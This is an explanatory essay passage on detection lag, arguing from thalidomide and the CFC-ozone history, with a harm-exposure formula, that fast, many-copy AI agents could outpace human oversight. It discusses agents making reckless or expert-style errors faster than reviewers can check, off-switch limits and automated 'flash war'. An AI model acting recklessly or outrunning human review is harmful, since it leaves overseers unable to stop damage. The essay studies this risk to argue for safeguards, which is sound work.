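# Detection lag in expert-made disasters and the speed of AI action

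## The claim, and how undetected harm adds up

Detection lag is the time from the start of a harmful action until someone able to stop it recognises the harm. It matters a great deal in expert-made disasters, the large harms that competent people or institutions cause unintentionally. Three examples are thalidomide, a sedative that damaged unborn children around 1960; the CFC gases in refrigerators and spray cans, which thinned the ozone layer; and the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Qualified people at established firms produced all three, and years passed before anyone with the power to act understood the harm.

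One argument about artificial intelligence holds that slow rollout limited the damage from expert-made disasters because it gave people time to notice and stop, and that advanced AI could repeat the same kinds of error without leaving that time. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, can work faster than a person can review each step, and its operator can run many copies at once.

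The argument holds even if the agent is not hostile. The agent might make the sort of mistake an expert makes, or it might be reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to others in pursuit of a narrow task without seeking power.

### The argument in steps

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey written at the Center for AI Safety for general readers, contains most of the argument. The rest is in later papers.

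1. **Competent people make serious errors, even with good intentions.** Hendrycks and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, neither of which they blame on competition. They also draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are "normal" in complex systems.
2. **Past errors spread slowly enough for people to notice them.** Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this claim. They list products that people first thought safe, among them leaded petrol, asbestos, CFCs and thalidomide, and they recommend slow rollouts so that time can reveal a flaw before it reaches a larger population.
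3. **AI can act faster than earlier technologies, and in many copies.** The same survey points out that anyone who holds an AI system can duplicate it with a copy and paste. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that deployments of one model may share its vulnerabilities.
4. **The same error could therefore do more harm before anyone stops it.** Hendrycks and colleagues draw this conclusion for war, where automated defences could trade attacks too quickly for humans to step in, much as trading programs drove down share prices in the flash crash of 2010. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, put the worry in general terms: by the time people properly understand what AI systems do in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

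The argument relies heavily on the claim about past errors, which has the weakest support. Lead and asbestos stayed in use for decades and reached vast numbers of people before there was enough evidence of the harm. The list in the 2023 survey shows that harm can stay hidden for a long time, but it does not show that slowness limited the damage in any of those cases. The survey offers slow rollout as a recommendation for the future. Testing the claim for a given disaster requires knowing how fast the product spread, how long it took people to recognize the harm, and what a faster spread would have done.

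Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply counting copies of a model, since each copy needs computing power, permissions and often local information before it can do useful work. Kolt and colleagues are more concerned about shared defects. Many products now build on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that developers adapt to particular uses, so a minor defect in one model can turn up in every product built on it. Ten thousand copies of one model are more likely to repeat the same mistake than ten thousand professionals, who make different mistakes and catch some of each other's. In that respect the copies resemble a mass-produced drug, where every tablet has the same fault. A shared fault also gives investigators a single cause to find, and a single repair may fix every copy.

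Speed alone does not defeat oversight. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the pace and volume of AI decisions can reduce a human reviewer's approval to a formality, but they add that automatic checks and narrow permissions can do part of the reviewer's work. They also insist that evidence for one link in such a chain is not evidence for the whole chain.

### Safety by trial and error

The idea that slowness protects people is older than the debate about AI. Its best-known statement comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling (2018) reviewed his work and later writers' responses to it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge argued that people could still control a technology early in its life, but knew too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control has become "costly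 and slow". A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that people know so little at first because the effects become evident only as they deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its control cost. He called a technology insensitive to error when people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and when the mistake costs little more than the right choice would have. In his studies of nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, the long lead times and heavy investment that came with large size could bring economies once a system was running, but they made a wrong decision slower and more expensive to correct.

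In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why the United States had escaped disaster from risky civilian technologies such as pesticides and nuclear power. They described trial and error as a loop in which people set a policy, observe its effects, correct what went wrong, and repeat. The loop works well when the effects of errors are bearably mild and intelligible feedback arrives fairly promptly.

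Morone and Woodhouse's history of pesticides has examples on both sides of that line. Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began to use the new sprays in the 1870s. Entomologists then enclosed a tree in netting with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly did. With DDT, persuasive evidence of harm took about twenty-five years to emerge. Morone and Woodhouse still concluded that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they expected, and that the long lag had slowed learning but not prevented it. That finding supports the claim that people can catch errors that spread slowly, though it can take them decades.

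The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was the strongest advocate of learning from error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the demand that people try nothing until they know it is safe. He thought that resilience, the ability to learn from mistakes and recover in better shape, is usually the better strategy. He had defended the same outlook in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, which he wrote did not refute his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". But he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. He differs from Morone and Woodhouse more in emphasis than in principle, and neither his book nor theirs supports waiting for feedback when the first error could be ruinous.

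When the two conditions are not met, Morone and Woodhouse advise creating them artificially and then proceeding by trial and error. Research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, came closest to their ideal. In the 1970s the rules prohibited the riskiest experiments and set containment levels for the others. Scientists deliberately tested worst cases, and regulators relaxed the rules as reassuring results came in.

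Two devices now common in software and finance limit the harm from errors. A staged release gives a change to a small group first and expands it only if nothing goes wrong, which keeps the first errors small. A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold, which limits what can happen before a person reacts.

Both devices have drawbacks. *Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) objects to Collingridge that the ability to correct mistakes is itself expensive, and that the expense depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of each error and the time a correction takes. A slow rollout also keeps a good product from people it would have helped.

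### Detect, understand, decide, intervene

Several things have to happen before a harmful act is stopped, and each takes time. In discussing why an off switch may not be enough to control an AI system, Sienicki and Sienicki give one possible sequence: detect, understand, decide, intervene.

The detection lag covers detecting and understanding the harm, and it ends at recognition. The response lag covers deciding and intervening, and it runs from recognition until the action stops. Part of the detection lag is latency, the time between an exposure and the first visible sign of its harm. An exposure is one person, machine, trade or system that the harmful product or action reaches. Vigilance cannot reveal a harm before it shows, although a good test may find an earlier sign of it. The person who recognises the harm has to be able to stop it, or to reach someone who can. If a doctor sees a pattern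 in a ward, the detection lag continues until the manufacturer or the regulator sees it too.

Sienicki and Sienicki attach several caveats to their sequence. The activities can overlap. An automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem, and some safeguards, such as never giving the system a permission, require no detection at all. The caveat that matters most for adding up harm is that stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave earlier consequences in place, some of which may not have appeared yet. Committed harm is harm that will still appear after the action has stopped, because the exposures have already happened. Reversal, which means undoing harm already done, is a separate task from stopping. A company can withdraw a drug in a day, but that does not help the patients who took it the day before.

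### The arithmetic

A short formula shows how these delays turn into numbers of people. It has five quantities:

- *r*, the rollout rate: the number of new exposures per day
- *h*, the chance that one exposure causes harm
- *k*, the number of cases people must see before they recognise a pattern
- *L*, the latency, in days
- *R*, the response lag, in days

If each exposure causes harm with chance *h*, it takes on average *k/h* exposures to produce *k* harmful cases. At *r* exposures a day, that takes *k/(hr)* days. The last of those cases stays invisible for another *L* days, so the detection lag is *k/(hr) + L*. The response then takes *R* days, and exposures continue throughout. The whole episode lasts *k/(hr) + L + R* days, and multiplying by *r* gives the total:

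**Exposures by the time of stopping = *k/h* + *r*(*L* + *R*)**

Multiplying again by *h* gives the expected number of injuries, *k* + *hr*(*L* + *R*).

Finding out about the harm takes *k/h* exposures, and a faster rollout only reaches that number sooner. Delay adds another *r*(*L* + *R*) exposures, which increase in proportion to the speed of the rollout. The two terms correspond to the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma, since *k/h* is the exposure needed for knowledge and *r*(*L* + *R*) is the exposure caused by slow control.

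Suppose a product harms one user in 1,000. The harm takes 240 days to show, roughly the time between taking thalidomide early in pregnancy and the birth. People recognise the pattern after ten cases, and the response takes 30 days. The table compares two rollout rates.

| | 1,000 exposures a day | 100,000 exposures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the tenth harmful exposure | 10 days | 2.4 hours |
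| Detection lag | 250 days | 240.1 days |
| Exposures by the time of stopping | 280,000 | 27.01 million |
| Total injuries | about 280 | about 27,000 |
| Injuries visible on the day of stopping | about 40 | about 3,000 |
| Committed harm | about 240 | about 24,000 |

The fast product causes its first harm sooner, and people recognise the harm ten days earlier, but it still injures almost a hundred times as many people. On the day of recognition, the two rollouts look alike from outside because each has ten known cases. The slow rollout has caused 240 further injuries, and the fast one 24,000.

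If the harm shows at once and someone can stop the action within an hour, the slow product injures about 10 people and the fast one about 14. The hundredfold increase in speed adds about four injuries because there is almost no delay for it to multiply. A very fast AI system that fails visibly and has an operator who can halt it may do less harm than a slow one whose failures stay hidden. A fast system with hidden failures is the dangerous combination. For the fast product in the table to do no more harm than the slow one, latency and response time together would have to fall from 270 days to 2.7 days.

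The formula also gives the exposure rate above which delay adds more injuries than it takes to detect the problem. In the example with 270 days of delay, that rate is only 37 exposures a day. With no latency and a one-hour response, it is 240,000 a day. Slowing down well below that rate saves very few people, since about *k* injuries must occur before anyone sees a pattern. A slow rollout can greatly reduce the harm from an error but cannot eliminate it.

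Running more copies of an agent raises *r*. A thousand copies each taking a hundred actions a day produce 100,000 exposures a day, the same as one system acting that often. The number of injuries depends on the product *hr*, so a system that makes a hundred times fewer mistakes per action but acts a hundred times as often does as much harm as before. More capable AI may therefore be no safer, even if it makes fewer mistakes per action.

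### Where the formula breaks down

Successful products spread at a growing rate, not the steady one assumed so far, and growth during the delay also multiplies the exposure that was needed to detect the harm. Suppose the product in the example starts at 1,000 exposures a day and its rate doubles every 30 days. The tenth harmful exposure comes after about nine days. The rate then doubles nine times during the 270 days of latency and response, and total exposure reaches about 27.2 million, roughly the same as if the product had run at 100,000 a day from the beginning. Starting small is therefore poor protection if expansion does not wait for the latency to pass. A staged release with stages shorter than the latency does little, except for harms that show early.

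Growth also changes the best time to intervene. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, where lockdowns and border closures do the most good before anyone has complete information. The case for strong measures may weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the measures prevent less, which is a harsher form of Collingridge's dilemma.

The number *k* can be small when the injury is rare and strange, as it was with thalidomide, but it grows when the same complaint is common for other reasons. Suppose one person in a hundred has the complaint anyway, and the product injures one user in a thousand. Among 10,000 users, about 100 would have it by coincidence, give or take 10, so the ten injuries from the product would be hard to tell from chance variation. The excess stands clearly above chance (three standard deviations) only after about 90,000 exposures, by which time the product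 has caused about 90 injuries. A harm that makes a common problem somewhat more common can therefore go undetected for much longer than an unusual harm of the same size.

The formula assumes that someone connects the visible cases as soon as the last necessary one appears. In practice, reports sit in different offices and people blame other causes. Each day that passes before someone makes the connection adds another *r* exposures, just as a day of latency does. The problem grows with the number of different errors in progress. Morone and Woodhouse note that American industry used more than sixty thousand chemicals, far too many for regulators to examine one at a time. A fleet of AI agents working on thousands of different tasks could put their overseers in the same position, with many patterns to find at once and *k* cases needed to recognize each one.

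The formula also treats exposures as separate events. But some harms arise when exposures affect one another, as when trading programs in the flash crash responded to each other's sales. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that brings down internet service, which causes further power cuts. In such a system, doubling the activity can much more than double the harm, and *h* is no longer a fixed number that anyone could estimate from the early cases.

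The most serious limit of counting to *k* is that it assumes people survive the first *k* cases and can learn from them. Morone and Woodhouse argue that waiting for errors to emerge is an unpromising strategy when a trial puts whole populations at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the stock market recovered quickly from the flash crash, but a country might not recover from an automated "flash war". Whether a particular AI error could be that severe is a separate question that needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress. If it could, even one case is too many, and neither a slow rollout nor a quick response is enough. Protection has to be in place before the first exposure, through limits on what the system can do and tests in settings where a failure stays contained.

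## Thalidomide, 1957 to 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a harmless replacement for barbiturates, the sleeping pills of the day, which could kill in overdose. Women who took it during a short stretch of early pregnancy had children with missing or shortened limbs and damage to the ears, eyes, heart and other organs. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, puts the number of children at over 10,000, and a paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, at about 15,000. Nobody is likely to establish the true figure, because many of the pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

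### From launch to withdrawal

Grünenthal put thalidomide on general sale in the autumn of 1957 under the name Contergan. The usual date is 1 October, though *The History of Thalidomide* gives November. The first affected child had been born nearly a year earlier, in December 1956, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had received sample tablets for her. Sales rose sharply through 1959. Japanese sales began in 1958, according to the *2020 Guide for the Management of Thalidomide Embryopathy* (Hinoshita, 2020), and companies eventually marketed the drug in 46 countries.

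The first complaints, from April 1959, were about nerve symptoms. Pharmacists and physicians told Grünenthal's representatives that patients had cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. In October a neurologist, Voss, who had diagnosed nerve inflammation in three long-term users, asked the company whether the drug could be responsible. It replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Voss presented the cases at a congress in April 1960, and many other doctors then came forward. When a second neurologist, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients, company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. By the end of May 1961 doctors knew of at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal had to take steps to restrict the drug to prescription.

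The malformations drew attention separately. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist, Weidenbach, described a child with phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of a limb are missing or very short and the hand or foot sits close to the body. He found no similar case in the German literature or in the records a Bavarian institution for disabled children had kept since 1913. By August 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that gross defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in his city, and perhaps a hundred times as common in some towns further west.

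Lenz and an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, found the cause independently. McBride delivered three babies with similar malformations at a Sydney hospital between 4 May and 8 June 1961. The case notes showed that thalidomide was the only drug the three mothers had received, and on 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. Lenz had been visiting affected families for months when two consecutive families mentioned Contergan on 11 and 12 November, as Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts. He telephoned Grünenthal and sent a registered letter on 16 November. Sales in West Germany stopped on 27 November.

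If Lenz's letter marks when the harm was recognized, the detection lag was a little over four years and the response lag was eleven days. That reading is generous to Grünenthal. The Bundestag paper refers to many earlier signs of harm to embryos that were ignored, and Vargesson notes that people still argue about when the company knew. If it knew earlier, part of those four years was response lag.

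Other countries followed at different speeds. Britain withdrew the drug within weeks. Klausen found that in New Zealand the manufacturers recalled it on 4 December 1961, but the health department ordered remaining stocks destroyed only on 27 July 1962, and inspectors were still seizing tablets from pharmacies and hospitals that August. Canada acted on 2 March 1962, three months after West Germany, although its government already knew of the suspicions, according to *The Canadian Tragedy*, an account on a Canadian thalidomide website. Some Canadian pharmacies still stocked the drug in mid-May, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. Japan waited until September 1962.

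### Why detection took four years

Thalidomide harmed an embryo only if the mother took it during a narrow window early in pregnancy. The German researcher Edelgard Nowack worked out the limits of that window in a 1965 paper, available in *English translations of 3 early German papers* (Newman, 2014). Nowack took 945 records of malformed infants whose mothers reported taking thalidomide and kept the 82 with a well-documented date of intake. The malformations followed from tablets taken between 34 and 50 days after the last menstrual period, or roughly 20 to 36 days after fertilisation. Most people who took Contergan were never in that window, and many women who were did not yet know they were pregnant. The damage was not visible until birth.

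The cases were also scattered. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* counts some 3,000 children with limb malformations reported by doctors around the world in the five years after the first case in 1956, but each doctor might see only one or two. McBride's hospital handled 4,000 births a year, so one obstetrician there could see three cases within five weeks. West Germany had no effective drug law, and its scientists and clinicians communicated poorly, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

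Asking mothers what they had taken often failed to reveal the drug. One family gave Lenz a list of ten drugs taken during the pregnancy, and Contergan was not on it. Time's *Medicine* column reported that A. L. Speirs, a Scottish doctor, got vague or negative answers from ten mothers of malformed babies and from their physicians. He had the prescription records searched and found that at least eight of the ten had taken the drug. Some women had taken it unknowingly because manufacturers put it into mixed preparations without naming it.

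Wrong information caused further delay. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker had detailed histories of 20 cases, and five of them mentioned Contergan. He stopped suspecting the drug because someone had told him that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births. The drug was not on sale in the United States, so the American figures supported his suspicion. When Lenz contacted him in November, Weicker rechecked a larger collection and found 34 mothers who had taken the drug.

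A test on pregnant animals might have made most of this detective work unnecessary, but Grünenthal did not run one before the launch. After the withdrawal, George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the British licensee, gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits, and on 28 April 1962 he reported that their young had shortened front legs. A 1954 study of another sedative, meprobamate, had already included mating treated rats and examining the pups. But a study of thalidomide in rats or mice could have missed the danger, since rat embryos more often died and disappeared than survived with deformities, and mice are less sensitive than rabbits. Several laboratories that repeated the work after 1962 found nothing.

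### Sales, births and the eight-month lag

Lenz presented his best-known evidence, a graph of phocomelia cases beside thalidomide sales, at the criminal trial of Grünenthal staff that opened in 1968. Time magazine reported that the two curves ran exactly parallel, with the malformations eight months behind.

That gap is expected from the length of a pregnancy, which is about 266 days from fertilisation. A woman who takes the drug 20 to 36 days after fertilisation therefore gives birth 230 to 246 days later, or about eight months.

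Two curves that rise together are weak evidence by themselves, because many things increased in West Germany in the late 1950s. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, addressed the possibility that doctors were just recording defects more carefully. By then 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns, about one in 600, had the new malformations, but other malformations had not become more common, as they should have if recording had improved. The American specialist Josef Warkany, who still doubted the link in April 1962, was convinced by the disappearance of the epidemic after the drug was withdrawn.

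Thalidomide continued to cause harm after sales ended. A West German woman who took the drug on the last day of sales could give birth to an affected child as late as the end of July 1962, or later if she took leftover tablets after that. This was committed harm, which ending sales could not prevent.

At the meeting recorded in Hinoshita (2017), *Proceedings of the International Symposium on Thalidomide Embryopathy in Tokyo, 2015*, Professor Ryoji Kayamori counted 309 Japanese victims. More than 50 of them were born in 1963 or later, after Japan had stopped sales, so committed harm made up at least a sixth of the total. Kayamori argued that these children might have escaped harm if Japan had acted when Europe did. Counting only them probably understates the harm from the ten-month delay, because women who took the drug after November 1961 were also giving birth in the second half of 1962,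 and Japanese cases peaked that year at 162.

Nobody could reverse the injuries. According to Vargesson, as many as 40% of severely affected babies died in infancy. Survivors had to wait for compensation, and Grünenthal offered a settlement of 100 million marks in 1970, according to the Associated Press (2012).

### Early, late and never approved

Because governments and companies made different decisions about the same drug, the countries can serve as a rough natural experiment.

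| Country | Sale | Affected children |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Autumn 1957 to November 1961 | About 5,000 |
| Japan | 1958 to September 1962 | 309 |
| Canada | April 1961 to March 1962 | About 115 |
| East Germany | Refused approval | 12 to 80, from smuggled tablets |
| United States | Never approved, trial tablets only | At least 17 |

The counts are not strictly comparable. The West German figure, from *The Duogynon controversy*, includes many children who died young, while the Japanese figure covers victims whom the state certified. Length of sale also does not fully explain the differences between the counts. Japan counted far fewer victims than West Germany, though it had more people and sold the drug for about as long. Its tablets were weaker, and the amount people bought presumably mattered too.

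Canada is the more useful comparison. *The revival of thalidomide* (2011) attributes about 115 cases to eleven months of licensed sale there. Scaled up to West Germany's population, that would be about 350 children, a small fraction of the German toll. Canada's late start limited the harm, but only because Germans and Australians had already supplied the evidence. Tablets that Canadians bought in April 1961 could not have led to an affected birth before about December, after West Germany had withdrawn the drug, so Canadian doctors had almost no chance to detect the harm from their own patients before the warning arrived. If use was steady, the three extra months of sale after the warning account for roughly 30 of the 115 children.

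### Kelsey's review and the trial tablets

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined. It was the second she had reviewed, and her supervisors expected it to be easy (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026). By law, a drug was automatically approved if the FDA did not reject the application within sixty days.

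Kelsey judged that the studies were incomplete and did not support Merrell's claims. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about four patients with nerve damage after 18 months to two years on the drug. Such reports helped convince her that the drug was less safe than advertised, and Vargesson adds that she was also concerned about its effects in pregnancy. The application was still pending when West Germany stopped sales, and Merrell withdrew it in March 1962. Kelsey held the drug back over nerve damage, a milder harm that doctors could see in their own patients, without having discovered the birth defects.

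By a rough estimate, a year of American sales without the delay would have harmed about 1,200 children at the Canadian rate and several times as many at the West German rate.

Thalidomide also harmed babies in the United States. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, nominally for research, and nearly 20,000 patients took them, several hundred of them pregnant. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected births, some of them from tablets mothers had obtained abroad. The government never tried to trace every case. *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (Weingartner, 2026) reports that doctors gave the drug to pregnant patients without telling them, and that the children now want recognition.

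### What limited the toll

Slow spread did little for West Germany, where sales grew for four years before anyone stopped them. The drug became one of the best-selling in the world. Slower growth would have exposed fewer children at any one time, but it would also have given doctors fewer cases to compare, and there is no good way to tell which effect would have been larger. Slow spread between countries did help. Canada gained a great deal by starting sales three and a half years after West Germany. If companies had launched the drug in all 46 countries on the same day, no country could have learned from another's births.

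Kelsey, the regulator, refused to let the sixty days run out, which probably spared over a thousand American children, the most spared in any one country. Her refusal worked because she asked for proof of safety before general sale, which almost nobody else with power over the drug had done.

The two doctors ended the disaster, but they may have shortened it by only a few months. Other German paediatricians were already close to finding the cause. Weicker had the right clue in August, and would probably have returned to it as cases accumulated. Even a few months mattered, because the drug harmed 5,000 children in West Germany, or about 100 for each month of sale, and more towards the end. McBride's hospital stopped using the drug on 13 June, but his suspicions didn't reach anyone who could stop the sales until 21 November, when Distillers in London learned of them. If the news had led Grünenthal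 to act in June, some 500 West German children might have escaped harm.

### The rules that followed

In October 1962 the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also ended automatic approval, so a drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it. Companies running trials had to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

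Regulations that the FDA issued in 1963 divided human testing into three phases. Under the current rules, Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 up to several hundred, and Phase 3 from several hundred to several thousand. The company must report what happened to the participants, and the FDA can halt a trial. These rules make staged release a legal requirement, which it was not when Merrell distributed thalidomide. Merrell gave the drug to nearly 20,000 people, more than most modern trials enrol, and learned nothing about birth defects because nobody systematically followed the pregnancies.

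Thalidomide's harm would still have been hard to detect in phased trials. A 3,000-patient trial like Merrell's would be expected to include only two or three affected births, and investigators would have had to wait eight months to see them. Later trials often excluded women who might become pregnant, which would have hidden the harm completely. Protection against another thalidomide therefore depends heavily on animal tests, which now cover several species and include pregnant animals.

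Some harms are too rare for any trial to detect, so regulators turned to reports from doctors after a drug goes on sale. Voss had reported nerve damage from thalidomide in 1959, but to the company that sold the drug rather than to a regulator. Britain set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs in response to thalidomide and began collecting doctors' reports in 1964. American regulators relied on a similar system when they paused a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021.

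## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1928 to today

Doctors recognised thalidomide's harm by examining injured children. But eleven years before anyone reported a large loss of ozone, two chemists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer. Their warning still came more than forty years after industry began to sell CFCs. The gases last so long that the ozone layer is still recovering, thirty years after rich countries stopped making them for general use.

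### A refrigerant chosen for its safety

Household refrigerators in the 1920s used sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia as coolants, and a leak could poison a family. In 1928 General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley to find a safer one. Midgley and two colleagues chose CFC-12, a molecule of one carbon, two chlorine and two fluorine atoms that did not burn and was barely toxic. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont then began to sell it as Freon.

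The safety tests were sound, and CFC-12 was as harmless in a kitchen as its makers believed. The makers tested for poison and fire because older refrigerants could be toxic or flammable. Nobody had reason to ask about the upper atmosphere, since the first chemical theory of the ozone layer, by the British scientist Sydney Chapman, appeared only in 1930.

After the Second World War, manufacturers also put CFC-12 and a related compound, CFC-11, into spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foam. The rounded totals in the table come from figures the manufacturers pooled and leave out some producers, mainly in communist countries.

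| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced, tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 5,000 |
| 1950 | 40,000 |
| 1960 | 150,000 |
| 1970 | 560,000 |
| 1974 | 810,000 |
| 1980 | 640,000 |
| 1987 | 810,000 |

Most of this gas soon escaped. *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), puts yearly releases of the two gases at more than 700,000 tonnes by the early 1970s.

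CFC production doubled about every five years between 1950 and 1970. At that pace, about half of all the CFCs ever made were less than five years old. CFCs took a long time to become common, but their use was growing fast by the time anyone worried about them.

### How a stable gas destroys ozone

The lower atmosphere soon removes most gases that people release. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, describes three ways this happens. Visible light breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine. Rain washes out gases that dissolve easily. Hydroxyl radicals, which are highly reactive molecular fragments, react with almost anything that contains a carbon-hydrogen bond. CFC-11 and CFC-12 are colourless, dissolve poorly and contain no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes them.

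Short-wave ultraviolet light can break CFC molecules, but oxygen and ozone absorb that light before it reaches the lower air. A CFC molecule must drift up to about 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, before that light can split it. Very few molecules are that high at any one time, so the average molecule of CFC-11 survives for about 50 years and the average molecule of CFC-12 for about 100.

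When the light does split a molecule of CFC-11, it frees a chlorine atom (Cl). Two reactions follow, in which O₃ is ozone, O₂ is ordinary oxygen and O is a single oxygen atom:

1. CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl
2. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Reactions 2 and 3 together turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so it acts as a catalyst. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules. The cycle pauses when the chlorine combines into hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, neither of which attacks ozone.

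Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it can cause skin cancer.

### The prediction of 1974

The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of CFCs in clean air. On a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971, he found CFC-11 in every air sample he tested. The atmosphere held almost all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 ever produced, according to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*. Lovelock and two colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

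Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where CFCs would end up. His funder, the US Atomic Energy Commission, let him study the question with money moved from his existing work on radioactivity. Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, chose the problem from several on offer. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

Recent research on other pollutants had supplied much of what Molina and Rowland needed. Andersen et al. (2018) trace the first warnings to 1970 and 1971, when the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen warned that nitrous oxide could harm the ozone layer, and Halstead Harrison and Harold Johnston warned that a planned fleet of high-flying aircraft could do the same. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone described the chlorine cycle while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the future space shuttle. Molina and Rowland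 connected that cycle to CFCs and published the result in *Nature* in 1974. They soon estimated that continued CFC production would eventually destroy 7% to 13% of the world's ozone.

Ozone varies so much with season and weather that nobody could yet detect the predicted loss directly, but scientists could test the steps expected to cause it. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. The amount of CFC-11 fell with height almost exactly as Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before. Later estimates of how long CFCs last in the air, made by comparing the amount industry had released with the amount remaining, also fell within the predicted ranges.

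In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans, the easiest use to give up because cheap substitutes existed. World production fell by about a fifth between 1974 and 1980, but other uses kept growing, and by 1987 production had returned to its 1974 level.

The case for going further weakened for a while. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. Ozone over Antarctica was already disappearing much faster.

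### The hole over Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since the 1950s, using an instrument that compares two wavelengths of sunlight, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. The instrument measures ozone in Dobson units, and the world average is about 300. The October average at Halley Bay fell from between 300 and 320 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984.

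Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the decline in May 1985 and suggested that CFCs were responsible. Ozone values had been falling since the late 1970s. Farman had at first doubted the station's ageing instrument and waited until a replacement gave the same low readings.

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978. Its processing software marked any value below 180 units as suspect, because nobody had ever seen a true value that low. The marked values stayed on file, contrary to a popular story that the computer deleted them. In 1984 the satellite team noticed a cluster of suspect readings and checked them against a ground instrument at the South Pole. The satellite appeared to be wrong because the ground instrument showed normal ozone, the result of an operating error discovered later. After the British paper, the satellite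 record quickly confirmed that the loss covered the entire south polar region. The lowest October readings dropped from 250 units in 1979 to 175 in 1983 and 125 in 1987.

Error filters like this one are needed because satellites produce false readings. But the threshold was based on past experience, and the ozone loss was outside that experience. A second check existed but failed through bad luck.

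Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemicals, but nobody had predicted the hole, which Rowland calls the greatest surprise in the whole story. The original cycle works best about 40 kilometres up, and most of the Antarctic loss was much lower, where there are too few single oxygen atoms for reaction 3.

Scientists found the missing steps within a few years. In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds traps the air over the pole, and temperatures fall to around −80°C, cold enough for thin clouds to form. On the surfaces of these clouds, the two harmless chlorine compounds react and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which attack ozone. The resulting ClO molecules pair up, and sunlight breaks the pairs and frees the chlorine again, so the cycle doesn't require single oxygen atoms. Most of the destruction takes place in six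 or seven weeks.

### Montreal, before the proof

In 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. On 16 September 1987, they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century.

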